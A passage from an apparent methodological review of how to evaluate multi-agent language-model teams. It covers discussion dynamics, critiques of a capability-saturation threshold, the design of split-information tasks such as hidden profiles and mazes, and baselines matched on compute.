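Headroom limits how much a team can gain, but it doesn't explain why discussion can make a team less accurate than its members were beforehand. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model offers one explanation. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent is corrected with probability a and a right one is misled with probability b. The two effects balance when the share of right agents is a/(a + b). Above this threshold, a round misleads more agents than it corrects, and accuracy falls. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.67. At an accuracy of 0.5, a round corrects 10% of the agents and misleads 5%, so accuracy rises to 0.55. At 0.8, it corrects 4% and misleads 8%, so accuracy falls to 0.76. Each round leaves 1 − a − b, here 0.7, of the previous distance from the threshold, so a second round brings these accuracies to 0.585 and 0.732, and further rounds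 move them closer to 0.67 without crossing it.

The threshold depends on the model's assumption that agents switch answers at constant rates, which isn't true of agents that follow a majority. A wrong agent might switch 40% of the time when most of its peers are right, and 5% when most are wrong. The outcome would then depend on which answer started with a majority, and no single threshold would describe it. Splitting evidence between agents also violates the assumption. An agent that can't work out the answer from its own documents may have almost no chance of becoming right until a message supplies the missing fact, and a good chance afterwards.

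Measuring how often agents change their answers isn't enough to show that discussion has such a threshold. Suppose the agents ignore each other and answer from scratch in every round, with a 60% chance of being right each time. A wrong agent then becomes right 60% of the time, and a right one becomes wrong 40% of the time. The formula gives a threshold of 0.6, even though no message had any effect. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore calls for a control without communication before anyone attributes the changes to persuasion.

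The threshold also applies to the agents' average accuracy, not the accuracy of the team's vote. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time and their vote is right 68% of the time. If they copy each other at random during discussion until all five agree, their average accuracy stays at 60%, but the accuracy of their vote falls from 68% to 60% because all five votes are now the same.

### Five architectures on six benchmarks

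Kim and Liu observed that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Four benchmarks used 50 to 100 tasks each, covering web research (BrowseComp-Plus), questions for financial analysts (Finance-Agent), crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) and office work (Workbench). The other two, which cover software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench), used 20 each.

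The study compares a single agent with four types of team. Independent agents work in parallel, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and combines their results. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other. All five setups use the same tools and task prompts.

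The table gives average success rates for four of the five architectures, sorted by the single agent's score. Three of the scores for independent agents come from rounded percentage changes, so they have only two decimals.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.318 | 0.21 | 0.319 | 0.347 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.278 | 0.322 |
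| Finance-Agent | 0.349 | 0.55 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| PlanCraft | 0.568 | 0.170 | 0.282 | 0.332 |
| Workbench | 0.629 | 0.56 | 0.621 | 0.664 |

The largest gain, about 81%, came on financial questions, where the centralised team raised the score from 0.349 to 0.631. But independent agents reached 0.55, so about 0.20 of the 0.28 gain appeared without any communication between the workers. On PlanCraft, the independent agents had the 70% loss. The teams that communicated scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher than the independent agents, with the hybrid team best at 0.346, but this improvement was much smaller than the loss from dividing the work.

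Kim and Liu attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could see, and a third did the crafting. In a financial analysis, separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations in parallel, while a single agent had to work through them one after another.

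Extra iterations may also explain part of the gain. The paper states that it matched total iterations and reasoning tokens, but according to its appendix, the single agent was limited to 10 iterations, while three debating agents could use 27 in total and the three workers in a centralised team could use 45.

The paper's "error amplification" factor, which is 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, estimates the extra computation that results from coordination failures. It is not a multiple of the error rate. The teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

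### Testing the 45% threshold

Kim and Liu derive the threshold from a regression that predicts each system's score from 19 factors. The estimated effect of more agents is 0.040 when the single agent's score is average, and it falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation that score rises. The effect therefore reaches zero at 0.17 standard deviations above the average (0.040 / 0.236), which they convert to a score of about 45%.

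The break-even point is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data are compatible with no effect (p = 0.487). Even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it.

The division also leaves out other terms that change when a single agent becomes a team, such as overhead and efficiency. According to the paper, each of these measures has one fixed value per architecture. With only five architectures, a regression can't cleanly separate the effects of five such measures from the effect of the number of agents.

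A more basic problem is that the measured gain tends to fall as the single-agent baseline rises, even if coordination does nothing. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so a lucky single-agent run raises the baseline and lowers the gain by the same amount, and an unlucky run does the reverse. Random variation alone therefore produces a downward slope when gains are plotted against baselines, an effect called regression to the mean. When the average gain is close to zero, a line fitted to the plot crosses zero near the average baseline, whatever tasks the study includes.

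Kim and Liu's regression predicts scores instead of gains, but this doesn't fully avoid the problem. The 260 configurations include the single agents whose scores supply the baseline, so for these agents the score being predicted rises one for one with the baseline. For teams, chance and differences between tasks weaken this relationship, which can appear in the regression as a declining benefit from more agents.

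The role of chance depends on how the paper defined the baseline. If the baseline was each model's own score on a benchmark, chance could matter a good deal, especially with 20 tasks. If it was the benchmark's average over all models, chance would matter less, but the baseline would have only six values. The paper describes the baseline as varying within benchmarks, yet lists its interaction with the number of agents among the factors that vary mainly between benchmarks.

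Kim and Liu don't discuss regression to the mean. The p-value for the declining benefit rises from 0.004 to 0.105 when they allow for dependence between results from the same benchmark, and to 0.084 when they instead correct for testing 19 coefficients at once. They therefore call this effect a directional pattern.

They nevertheless describe capability saturation as their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the baseline itself passes both checks. But that coefficient is positive, which means that teams also score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. This can be true even if the gain from using a team never declines. A term showing that architectures with high error amplification do relatively worse at high baselines provides somewhat better support. It passes the first check (p = 0.030) but isn't among the three terms that pass the second.

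Adding the baseline also didn't improve predictions for configurations left out of the fit. The share of variation explained was 0.363 without the baseline, 0.358 with it, and 0.373 once the regression included all the interactions. These differences are tiny compared with the standard deviation of 0.170 across the parts of the data used for testing. Kim and Liu reported a share of 0.513 for the earlier version, which had four benchmarks.

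Task structure varies along with difficulty and, judging by the table, seems to matter more. Single agents scored between 0.318 and 0.349 on three benchmarks, all below the threshold, but the best team gained 0.029 on web research, 0.006 on command-line work and 0.282 on financial questions. Above the threshold, the decentralised team gained 0.035 on Workbench and lost 0.236 on PlanCraft, although Workbench had the higher baseline. A rule based only on the baseline can't explain these differences.

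Kim and Liu also assign each benchmark a complexity score, but the scores for the two extremes, Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419), are nearly the same. The score also isn't independent evidence, because it partly reflects how badly teams did on each benchmark.

The paper's main validation is that the rule matched the results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper doesn't specify what counts as a match. Leaving out Gemini 3 Flash and comparing the single agent with whichever of the four teams did best reproduces the figure from the published scores, with 15 matches out of 16. Using the four teams' average instead gives 13 out of 16.

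Chance alone could produce many such matches. Suppose every single agent and team has a 45% chance on every task, so that coordination has no effect. With 20 tasks, the single agent's score will vary by about 11 points from run to run. The teams' average will usually be higher than a single-agent score below 45% and lower than one above it. The rule would be right about 85% of the time when the single agent is compared with the teams' average, and about two-thirds of the time when it is compared with the best team. The actual single-agent scores ranged from 5% to 80%, too widely for luck alone, so chance explains less of the real result than of this example.

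The scores give some evidence that teams can hurt strong agents. The single agent solved at least 45% of the tasks in seven of the 16 combinations. The best of the four teams beat it in only one of those seven, even though picking the best of four favours the teams. But five of the seven come from SWE-bench Verified, so the result may reflect that benchmark more than the single agent's baseline score. The evidence for gains below the 45% threshold is weaker. The best team beat the single agent in all nine of those combinations, but the teams' average did so in only six. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who used only the centralised teams and included Gemini 3 Flash, found that they beat the single agent in 5 of 18 comparisons and scored 0.042 lower on average.

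With 20 tasks, few of these individual comparisons mean much. If the team and the single agent got different results on 35% of the tasks, the team would need a gain of about 31 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Kim and Liu also report that their regression correctly predicts the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks, compared with 20% for a random choice. When they applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. The best team gained 0.03 with GPT-5.2, which scored 0.45 alone, and 0.14 with each of two Gemini models, which scored 0.36 and 0.34 alone. This fits the idea that the gain declines as the single-agent score rises, but three models on one benchmark can't establish a threshold.

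The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the 45% figure more cautiously, as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

A better test would run the single agent twice on every task. The evaluator would use the first run to group tasks by difficulty and the second to calculate the gain, so a lucky first run couldn't lower the measured gain. The test would also vary difficulty within one kind of task, for example by adding reasoning steps to the fire files while dividing the evidence among the agents in the same way. If the gain still declined as the files became easier, differences between benchmarks couldn't be the cause.

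## Building tasks that split information between agents

A test of communication needs tasks that agents fail when they don't communicate, but tasks that are too hard hide any gain. Split-information tasks can meet both requirements by dividing the facts needed for the answer among the agents. No agent can work out the answer from its own part, however capable it is, but the same model finds it easily with all the parts in one context. If a team fails such a task, the agents probably didn't share information effectively, since the model can do the reasoning.

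Suppose the alarm log in the warehouse fire case shows only that the fire began in bay 4, and the electrician's report lists one faulty device in each of six bays. A reader can identify the device that started the fire only by combining the two documents.

### Four design rules

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give four rules for designing tasks that split information between agents, and they use these rules to build 32 tasks for pairs of agents. Three of the rules come from the maze test in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025).

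No single part may be enough to find the answer. Otherwise one agent can solve the task and the messages are optional.

The information split between the agents must together be enough to solve the task, and the tested model should solve the task nearly every time when it has all of that information. Otherwise, the results will mix reasoning errors with communication errors.

A program should check the answer, because a model acting as judge would add its own errors to the comparison. Sun and colleagues use tasks such as shortest paths, orderings and constraint puzzles, where a program can compute the correct result.

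Finally, the content should allow several equally good descriptions, so that the agents have to agree on their terms. Davidson and colleagues describe two copies of grok-3 in a maze. One gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the other read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way, so the first messages didn't reveal the mismatch.

This last rule adds a second way to fail, because agents can share every relevant fact and still misunderstand each other. An evaluator who only wants to know whether agents bring up what they know can skip the rule and use plain sentences with one obvious reading.

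### A hidden profile, step by step

In some split-information tasks, one agent's part is merely incomplete. In a hidden profile, it points to the wrong answer.

Suppose three agents have to choose between suppliers A and B, and seven facts of equal weight bear on the choice. Three facts (a1, a2 and a3) favour A, and every agent reads all of them. Four facts favour B. Every agent reads one of these (b0), and each of the other three goes to a different agent.

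| Who is counting | Facts for A | Facts for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a1, a2, a3 | b0, b1 | A, 3 to 2 |
| Agent 2 | a1, a2, a3 | b0, b2 | A, 3 to 2 |
| Agent 3 | a1, a2, a3 | b0, b3 | A, 3 to 2 |
| An agent with every fact | a1, a2, a3 | b0, b1, b2, b3 | B, 4 to 3 |

All three agents count correctly, but if they vote without conferring, they all choose A, which is wrong. Exchanging verdicts makes matters worse, because each agent hears two more votes for A.

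Exchanging facts works, but slowly. When agent 1 reports b1, the other two count 3 to 3. When agent 2 adds b2, agent 3 has all four facts for B and counts 4 to 3, while agents 1 and 2 are still at 3 to 3. Those two can reach B only if agent 3 reports b3 or persuades them in some other way. If one private fact never comes up, the agents that lack it count a tie at best.

The designer can make the exchange harder without making the reasoning harder by adding shared facts that favor A. Suppose n agents all see s facts for A and one fact for B, and each agent also holds one private fact for B. Each agent then sees s facts for A and two for B, while the group as a whole has s for A and n + 1 for B. When s is more than 2 and less than n + 1, every agent's own facts favor A but the combined facts favor B. With five agents and s = 3, an agent needs to hear only two of the other four private facts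 to prefer B. With s = 5, it needs all four.

More samples don't help the silent agents. A vote works when the voters' errors are independent. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on nearly 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox. Most guesses were far off, but the median was close to the true weight because independent errors cancel out. In the supplier task, the errors add up because they have a common source, the three facts for A that everyone reads.

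Suppose each agent miscounts one time in ten and picks B by accident. A vote of three is then right 2.8% of the time, and a vote of 15 is right about 0.003% of the time. Larger pools make the wrong answer more likely, because no number of samples from agent 1 will contain b2 or b3. But an evaluator who gives credit if any of the 15 attempts is right would record 79%, although no attempt contained a good reason to prefer B. The silent baseline therefore needs a rule for choosing one final answer.

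With two suppliers, random guessing is right half the time, so a team can improve on the silent vote and still do no better than chance, as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment.

### HiddenBench

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile task in 1985 to study how groups pool what they know. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 25 years of such experiments. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Consilience*, groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and they found the right answer less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

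Part of this follows from probability. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time and a private fact 30% of the time. All three private facts in the supplier example would come up in only 2.7% of discussions.

HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks by Li and colleagues, applies this design to language models. Five tasks come from published experiments on people, three are new and written by hand, and GPT-4.1 generated the other 57.

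In one of the handwritten tasks, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. The shared facts make North Hill look like a poor choice: its school lacks privacy and a mudslide blocks the walking trails. West City has hotels with supplies, and East Town has shelter and volunteers. The four private facts rule out both West City and East Town. The river is just below the bridge to West City, and a dam upstream is about to release water. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a massive fire has blocked the truck. Ruling out each town requires combining two facts held by two leaders. The driveway to North Hill remains open.

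Li and colleagues tried the three handwritten tasks on 24 groups of four people and on groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 |

People and GPT-4.1 both scored higher after discussion, but still well below the score with all the facts. Neither found the joined tasks easy, so some of the errors that remained after discussion were probably reasoning errors.

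Li and colleagues set a stricter standard for the generated tasks. They prompted GPT-4.1 to write tasks in which each participant's facts favour a decoy, all the facts together leave only one answer, and removing any private fact makes that answer uncertain. They then ran each of 200 candidates without discussion, ten times with the facts split and ten times with all the facts. A task passed if GPT-4.1 was right at most 20% of the time with split facts and at least 80% of the time with all of them. Only 57 tasks passed. The screening tested the first two requirements but not the third, so some of these tasks may be solvable with a private fact missing.

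Across the 15 models, accuracy averaged 30.1% after discussion and 80.7% when agents had all the facts. Accuracy with all the facts ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%, so the tasks were not easy for every model even when the information wasn't split.

The instructions probably contributed to the low scores. They didn't mention that the agents held different facts, and they asked for messages of only one or two sentences. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 0.367 when the prompt mentioned that the agents held different facts and 0.467 when it told them to share everything.

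Li and colleagues added each agent's full information to its first message to test whether the agents could use the facts once they had them. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.037 to 0.926 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.173 to 0.982. GPT-4.1 scored 0.800 with a milder procedure, in which each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason against the leading option in two opening rounds. The agents could therefore do the reasoning, and most failures came from facts that nobody mentioned.

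The size of these improvements is less certain than their direction. GPT-4.1 scored 0.321 without any help on the 58 tasks for four agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.550 on all 65. The 18 tasks must have been unusually hard, or the runs must have differed in some other way.

The evidence on group size is even weaker. For GPT-4.1, the improvement from discussion was 0.348 in groups of three and 0.006 in groups of seven. But groups of different sizes had different tasks, and every size except four had only five to seven tasks. Groups of six also improved more (0.197) than groups of five (0.064).

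Babu and colleagues later ran HiddenBench-style tasks on 12 models with a controller that chose which agent spoke next and what kind of contribution to request. This setup sometimes beat a baseline in which every agent saw all the evidence, so the shortfall from full information can be negative even on tasks built to reward pooling information.

### Split mazes and who speaks first

In a hidden profile, agents mainly have to mention the right facts. The maze test by Davidson and colleagues also requires them to agree on a description and act on it together. Each maze is a six-by-six grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls. Two agents each get a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents have to agree on every move and have up to 50 turns.

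The agents can write their messages in any format. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracts the agreed route from the conversation, and a program then checks it under many possible coordinate systems. The score gives partial credit. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models under three conditions: a single agent saw the complete maze, a single agent had to combine two incomplete maps of it, or two copies of the model each saw one of the incomplete maps. The second condition separates the difficulty of merging two maps from the difficulty of talking to a partner. About half the models were nearly perfect with the complete maze, and about a third did significantly worse when they had to merge the maps. Nearly all did even worse as a pair.

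In the terms used here, the collaboration gap is a shortfall from full information. The experiment doesn't measure the communication gain, because no condition tested an agent alone with half the map. Such an agent might do fairly well by guessing. If each hidden cell independently has a 70% chance of being open, a route through four of them is open about 24% of the time, and partial credit would raise the score further.

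In pairs of different models, the opening message affected the score. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In a typical opening, o3 defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells, while gpt-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. When gpt-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time.

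Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the start of the conversation before a second copy of the weaker model took its place. A single opening message from o3 raised the score substantially. When o3 joined later instead, it helped less the longer the two weak agents had already talked. At its first turn, o3 had seen only half the maze, so it couldn't have handed over the solution. But gpt-4.1-mini often didn't share its map at all, so a message from o3 may have helped by supplying more of the map as well as by fixing the terms. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

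An evaluator therefore needs to test a mixed team in both speaking orders, because the same pair of models could look good or bad depending on which one speaks first.

The free format also caused scoring errors. Some pairs of claude-sonnet-4 agents split up to explore separately. The instructions didn't clearly forbid this, but the grading program couldn't handle it. GPT-5's few failures on these mazes came from a coordinate scheme that the program didn't recognise. On eight-by-eight and ten-by-ten mazes, GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as alone, while the other strong models tested at those sizes did considerably worse in pairs. A harder test for GPT-5 would need larger mazes, but most models had trouble merging the two copies of mazes larger than six by six, even when working alone.

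### Private information that doesn't fit in one message

In the supplier example, each agent can send its private fact in one sentence. Other tasks require a back-and-forth conversation, because an agent has too much information to send and doesn't know which part its partner needs. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) includes five games of this kind for pairs of agents. In one, a player describes a photograph and the other has to find it among six. In another, each player has a table of people, and together they have to find the one person who appears in both tables.

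Each player could write 128 tokens in total, and the two players shared 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With two turns, one player summarises what it knows and the other answers. With 16 turns, they can ask and reply, but each message has at most 16 tokens. A good pair should never do worse with more turns, because it can always split its two-turn messages into shorter pieces. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of interaction over a single summary, rather than the benefit of communicating at all.

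In most cases, allowing more turns added nothing. On questions about a pair of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16, while the same model without extended thinking rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. In the photograph game, all the models did worse with 16 turns. They often answered too early, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average. Because each turn was so short, the players exchanged less text than they did with two turns. The lower scores are partly due to the models leaving most of their turns unused.

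In the game with the tables of people, scores did rise with more turns, but much of the gain came from guessing. A program that proposed a random person at each turn improved in the same way. With 16 turns, it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking. Without this baseline, the game would have looked like the one clear case in which models benefit from conversation.

A rough comparison suggests the photograph game has room for improvement. People who played a similar game found the right image 86–91% of the time with about 60 words per conversation. They had more images to choose from, but they spoke aloud and had no limit on words or turns.

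A task can be less interactive than it looks. In one chess task, two players each see a position from the same game and have to say which came earlier. One message giving the number of pieces on the board is usually enough, since that number never rises during a game, so a good pair would gain little from further turns. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro found this method, and the weaker models stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

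### Tests on newer models

Most of these results come from 2025 models. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 341 problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers, software and similar sources. Each problem had an identified minimal set of facts that settles the answer. Success was 22.9 percentage points lower on average when the facts were spread over a team than when one model received them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in the original documents.

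The first drop is the shortfall from full information, so the problem persists with newer models and more realistic material. The second drop is harder to interpret because the experiment had no single agent that searched all the documents. Such an agent would also miss some facts, so part of the 19.9 points may come from the difficulty of long documents rather than from working in a team.

TeamGym also shows that how the facts are split can change which team design looks best. On the legal problems, Park and colleagues compared agents that spoke in turn, each choosing the next speaker, with agents that all answered at once. Speaking in turn was 3.9 points better when the whole team could see one of the facts from the start, but 9.8 points worse when the team included an extra member with no relevant fact.

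Mansuri and colleagues ran a hidden-profile test on nine models and asked when discussion can overturn a wrong majority. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority keeps quiet with probability c, and an agent that keeps quiet adopts the majority's answer with probability a. When agents speak up instead, dissent moves the group towards the right answer at a net rate γ. In each round, a small minority of right agents then changes in size by a factor of

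1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows only if this is more than 1, which requires c < γ/(γ + a). With invented rates of γ = 0.2 and a = 0.3, the minority grows only if agents hide their disagreement less than 40% of the time.

The experiments broadly agreed with the model. Relative to this limit, the gain over a vote taken before discussion shrank as agents withheld more. Forcing agents to always go along with the majority nearly eliminated the gain, but forcing them to always speak up raised it for only one of four models. Models that reason before answering withheld less but adopted the majority's answer more readily, and several gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off.

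Mansuri and colleagues made an exception to the rule that no part may be enough. They gave some agents enough evidence to solve the task alone, so that they could control how many started with the right answer. Their test measures whether an informed minority can persuade the rest. In the supplier example, no agent starts with enough evidence, so the agents have to discover the right answer together. A team could do well on one kind of task and badly on the other.

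### Admission checks

A task that looks correctly split may still be solvable from one part, from general knowledge or by luck. An evaluator should therefore test every task under several conditions before comparing teams, and discard any task that fails.

| What the agent receives | Required result | Fault in a task that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The question without evidence | No better than guessing | The model knows the answer already, or the wording gives it away |
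| One part, tested separately for each agent | Rarely right | One agent doesn't need the others |
| Everything | Nearly always right | The task is too hard, or the answer key is wrong |
| Everything except one private fact | No longer reliably right | That fact is unnecessary |

Evaluators can also compare the team with a simple program that guesses, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. This comparison matters most when agents can propose several answers and learn whether each was right. In the example with six faulty devices, a single guess succeeds one time in six, but a team that can try three devices succeeds half the time without reading anything.

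The second check should test each agent's part separately, because an average can hide a faulty split. If one of four agents gets the answer 80% of the time and the others never do, the average is 20%, even though the task hardly needs a team. In the last check, if two agents hold copies of the same decisive fact, removing one copy changes nothing, so the evaluator has to remove both.

A handful of runs isn't enough for these checks. Suppose a model can solve a task from one part of the information 30% of the time. A rule that admits tasks with at most two successes in ten runs would admit this task 38% of the time. Allowing at most eight successes in 40 runs lowers this to about 11%. Since some faulty tasks will still pass by luck, the evaluator should measure the baselines again on the admitted tasks and use only the new runs in the comparison.

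Park and colleagues applied most of these checks to TeamGym. They confirmed that no participant could answer from its own material alone, removed the facts one at a time, and repeated some of the checks with a model that had not helped to build the tasks. However, their test of a single model with all the material was lenient, because GPT-5.5 had to succeed only once in repeated attempts. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, so the single model's measured score matters more here than whether the task passed.

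### Does the split create the need for communication?

If a file fits in one agent's context, the sensible solution is to give that agent the whole file. An evaluator who divides it between five agents creates an artificial coordination problem, and a benchmark of such tasks could reward developers for solving problems that would not arise in practice.

Some organisations already face barriers to pooling information. Davidson and colleagues mention software projects where agents have different access rights or the code is too long for one context, and systems where agents with different owners keep information private. Li and colleagues point to specialists treating the same patient, security teams with separate logs, and intelligence analysts with partial evidence. In such cases, an agent with full information isn't an available alternative.

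These cases call for different tests. Context size is the weakest reason to split information, because a model with a larger context may be able to read the whole file, and a single agent working in stages from its own notes may already be able to handle it. Access rights are a stronger reason, but they may also limit what agents can tell each other. If a hospital isn't allowed to give one agent a patient's full record, it may not want the other agents to copy that record into a chat either. The tasks in HiddenBench and the mazes let agents share everything they know. A test for a hospital would have to specify which facts agents can share and count a forbidden disclosure as a failure, even when the answer is right.

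The split should also resemble how information is divided within the organisation. HiddenBench deliberately includes only tasks in which the shared facts are misleading. How often this happens in real work is unknown, so HiddenBench's average of 30.1% does not estimate how often deployed teams fail. A company that wants such an estimate could take past cases, give each agent the documents its department held, and keep the cases where one department already had the answer.

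## Comparing a team with one agent on equal resources

Tasks that split the evidence make communication necessary, but a team's score also depends on how much work the team does. Suppose the five agents in the warehouse fire case each write an answer, read the other four answers, and revise their own twice. K agents over T rounds make KT model calls, so this debate takes 5 × 3 = 15. A single agent that reads its documents and answers once makes one call. If the debate scores higher, the gain may come from the messages, the 14 extra calls, or both.

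A third score can separate the two effects. Let f be the best score that agents can reach on the team's budget without communicating. Then

team − single pass = (team − f) + (f − single pass).

The first bracket measures coordination and the second measures extra computation. If the team scores 0.70, the single pass scores 0.60 and f is 0.68, coordination accounts for only 0.02 of the team's 0.10 lead. Measuring f exactly would require trying every way to spend the budget without communication, which is impossible. But the score of any one of these methods, such as a majority vote, sets a minimum for f and so a maximum for the effect of coordination. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi builds PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) around this identity.

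### Six resources

"The same budget" can mean several things. *PACE* asks evaluators to record six resources for both the team and the single agent. For each resource, the last column gives one way the comparison can mislead even when both use the same amount.

| Resource | What to count | What equal amounts can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Intermediate reasoning in all calls | Long prompts full of other agents' messages |
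| Total tokens | Input and output in all calls | Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens |
| Money | The provider's charges | Prices change and differ between models |
| Latency | Time, either summed over all calls or from start to finish | Parallel work is faster but can cost more |
| Samples | Independent attempts at the task | One attempt may take one call or twenty |
| Tool calls | Searches, program runs and tests | Some tools reveal much more than others |

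Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares the six resources one at a time, because no exchange rate between seconds and dollars suits every user. The evaluator names the resources to match before seeing any results, since afterwards it would be easy to pick whichever one favours the team. For each resource, the evaluator then reports whether they held it equal, held it roughly equal, only measured it, or have no figure for it. A missing figure stays blank, because a zero would mean the system used none.

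### Four kinds of baseline and the directional rule

*PACE* sorts comparisons by type of baseline. A single pass is one answer from one agent, so a team's lead over it combines the effects of coordination and extra computation. A sampled baseline combines several independent attempts, which tests whether communication adds anything beyond repetition, but its total resource use may differ from the team's. A resource-matched baseline has the same limit as the team on a named resource, such as thinking tokens. A frontier sweep runs the baseline at many budgets and plots its score against its resource use, so the evaluator can find the baseline's score at the team's level of use.

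A team and a baseline can rarely use exactly equal resources, but they don't need to if the evaluation only has to show the direction of the effect. An agent can leave part of a larger budget unused, so the best score achievable without communication can't fall as the budget grows. A baseline that used no more than the team and scored at least as well therefore rules out a gain from coordination. Evaluators can claim a gain only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much.

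| | Baseline used no more | Baseline used at least as much |
|---|---|---|
| Team scores higher | Undecided | Gain over this baseline |
| Team scores the same or lower | No gain | Undecided |

Suppose the team scores 0.70 with 20,000 tokens. If a vote scores 0.72 with 12,000 tokens, the team has no gain over voting. If the vote scores 0.66 with 12,000 tokens, the result is inconclusive, because a few more samples might have closed the gap. If it still scores 0.66 with 25,000 tokens, the team has a gain over voting, although some other method without communication might do better. When the evaluator has named several resources, the condition has to hold for each of them, so a vote that used fewer tokens but more searches doesn't rule anything out.

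The rule treats the scores as exact. With a few hundred tasks they aren't, so the difference also needs an interval.

### How many samples cost as much as a debate

Suppose one independent sample has a prompt of c tokens and an answer of ℓ tokens. A debate makes KT calls of this size. In each of the T − 1 rounds after the first, each of the K agents also reads K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens. The whole debate therefore uses

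KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

tokens. Dividing by the cost of one sample, and writing r for ℓ/(c + ℓ), the answer's share of that cost, gives the number of samples with the same total:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

With five agents and three rounds, the debate uses as many tokens as 15 + 40r samples. If the prompt and the answer are equally long, r is 0.5 and the debate uses as many tokens as 35 samples. A vote of five samples uses only a seventh of that, though it looks like the natural comparison for five agents. With a long file and a short answer, r might be 0.05, and the debate is equivalent to 17 samples. If each agent rereads all earlier messages, including its own, in every round, the formula becomes KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r, and the equivalent number of samples at r = 0.5 rises from 35 to 52.5.

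The number of samples that matches the debate also depends on which resource is held equal. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and the prompt and answer have 500 tokens each. One sample then costs as much as 3,000 input tokens. The debate's 15 calls cost as much as 45,000 input tokens, and reading the messages adds another 20,000, so the debate costs the same as about 22 samples. At equal output, it matches 15 samples. A report that a debate "matched the budget" of a vote could refer to any of these comparisons.

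The formula is useful for planning, but it assumes that all messages have the same length, so the final comparison needs the logged token counts. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a debate with five agents and three rounds used about as many tokens as 22 samples. The debate scored 0.015 below voting, but 0.002 above it when he counted only output tokens.

A larger pool is much harder to match. If a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a vote of five is right 68% of the time and a vote of 35 is right 89% of the time. To match the vote of 35, the debate has to raise each agent's accuracy from 60% to 74% if the five final answers are still independent, and to 89% if the agents always agree in the end. The standard is lower on real benchmarks because copies of a model make many of the same errors.

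### An apparent gain that turns into a loss

In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. Averaged over two models and seven benchmarks, a debate between five agents scores 0.715, which is 4.5 points higher than a single run (0.670) but about 3 points lower than a vote over the five agents' first answers (0.747).

This comparison doesn't require token counts, because the debate had to produce those five first answers before it could begin, so the vote used fewer tokens. Since the vote also scored higher on average, the debate rounds produced no average gain. The vote did at least as well in eight of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other six, the debate beat a vote that used fewer tokens, so those results don't show whether it would beat a vote with equal resources. Choi and colleagues don't count the first answers as a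 round, so their two-round debate has three rounds in the formula above, and a vote with equal resources would need between 15 and 55 samples, depending on r.

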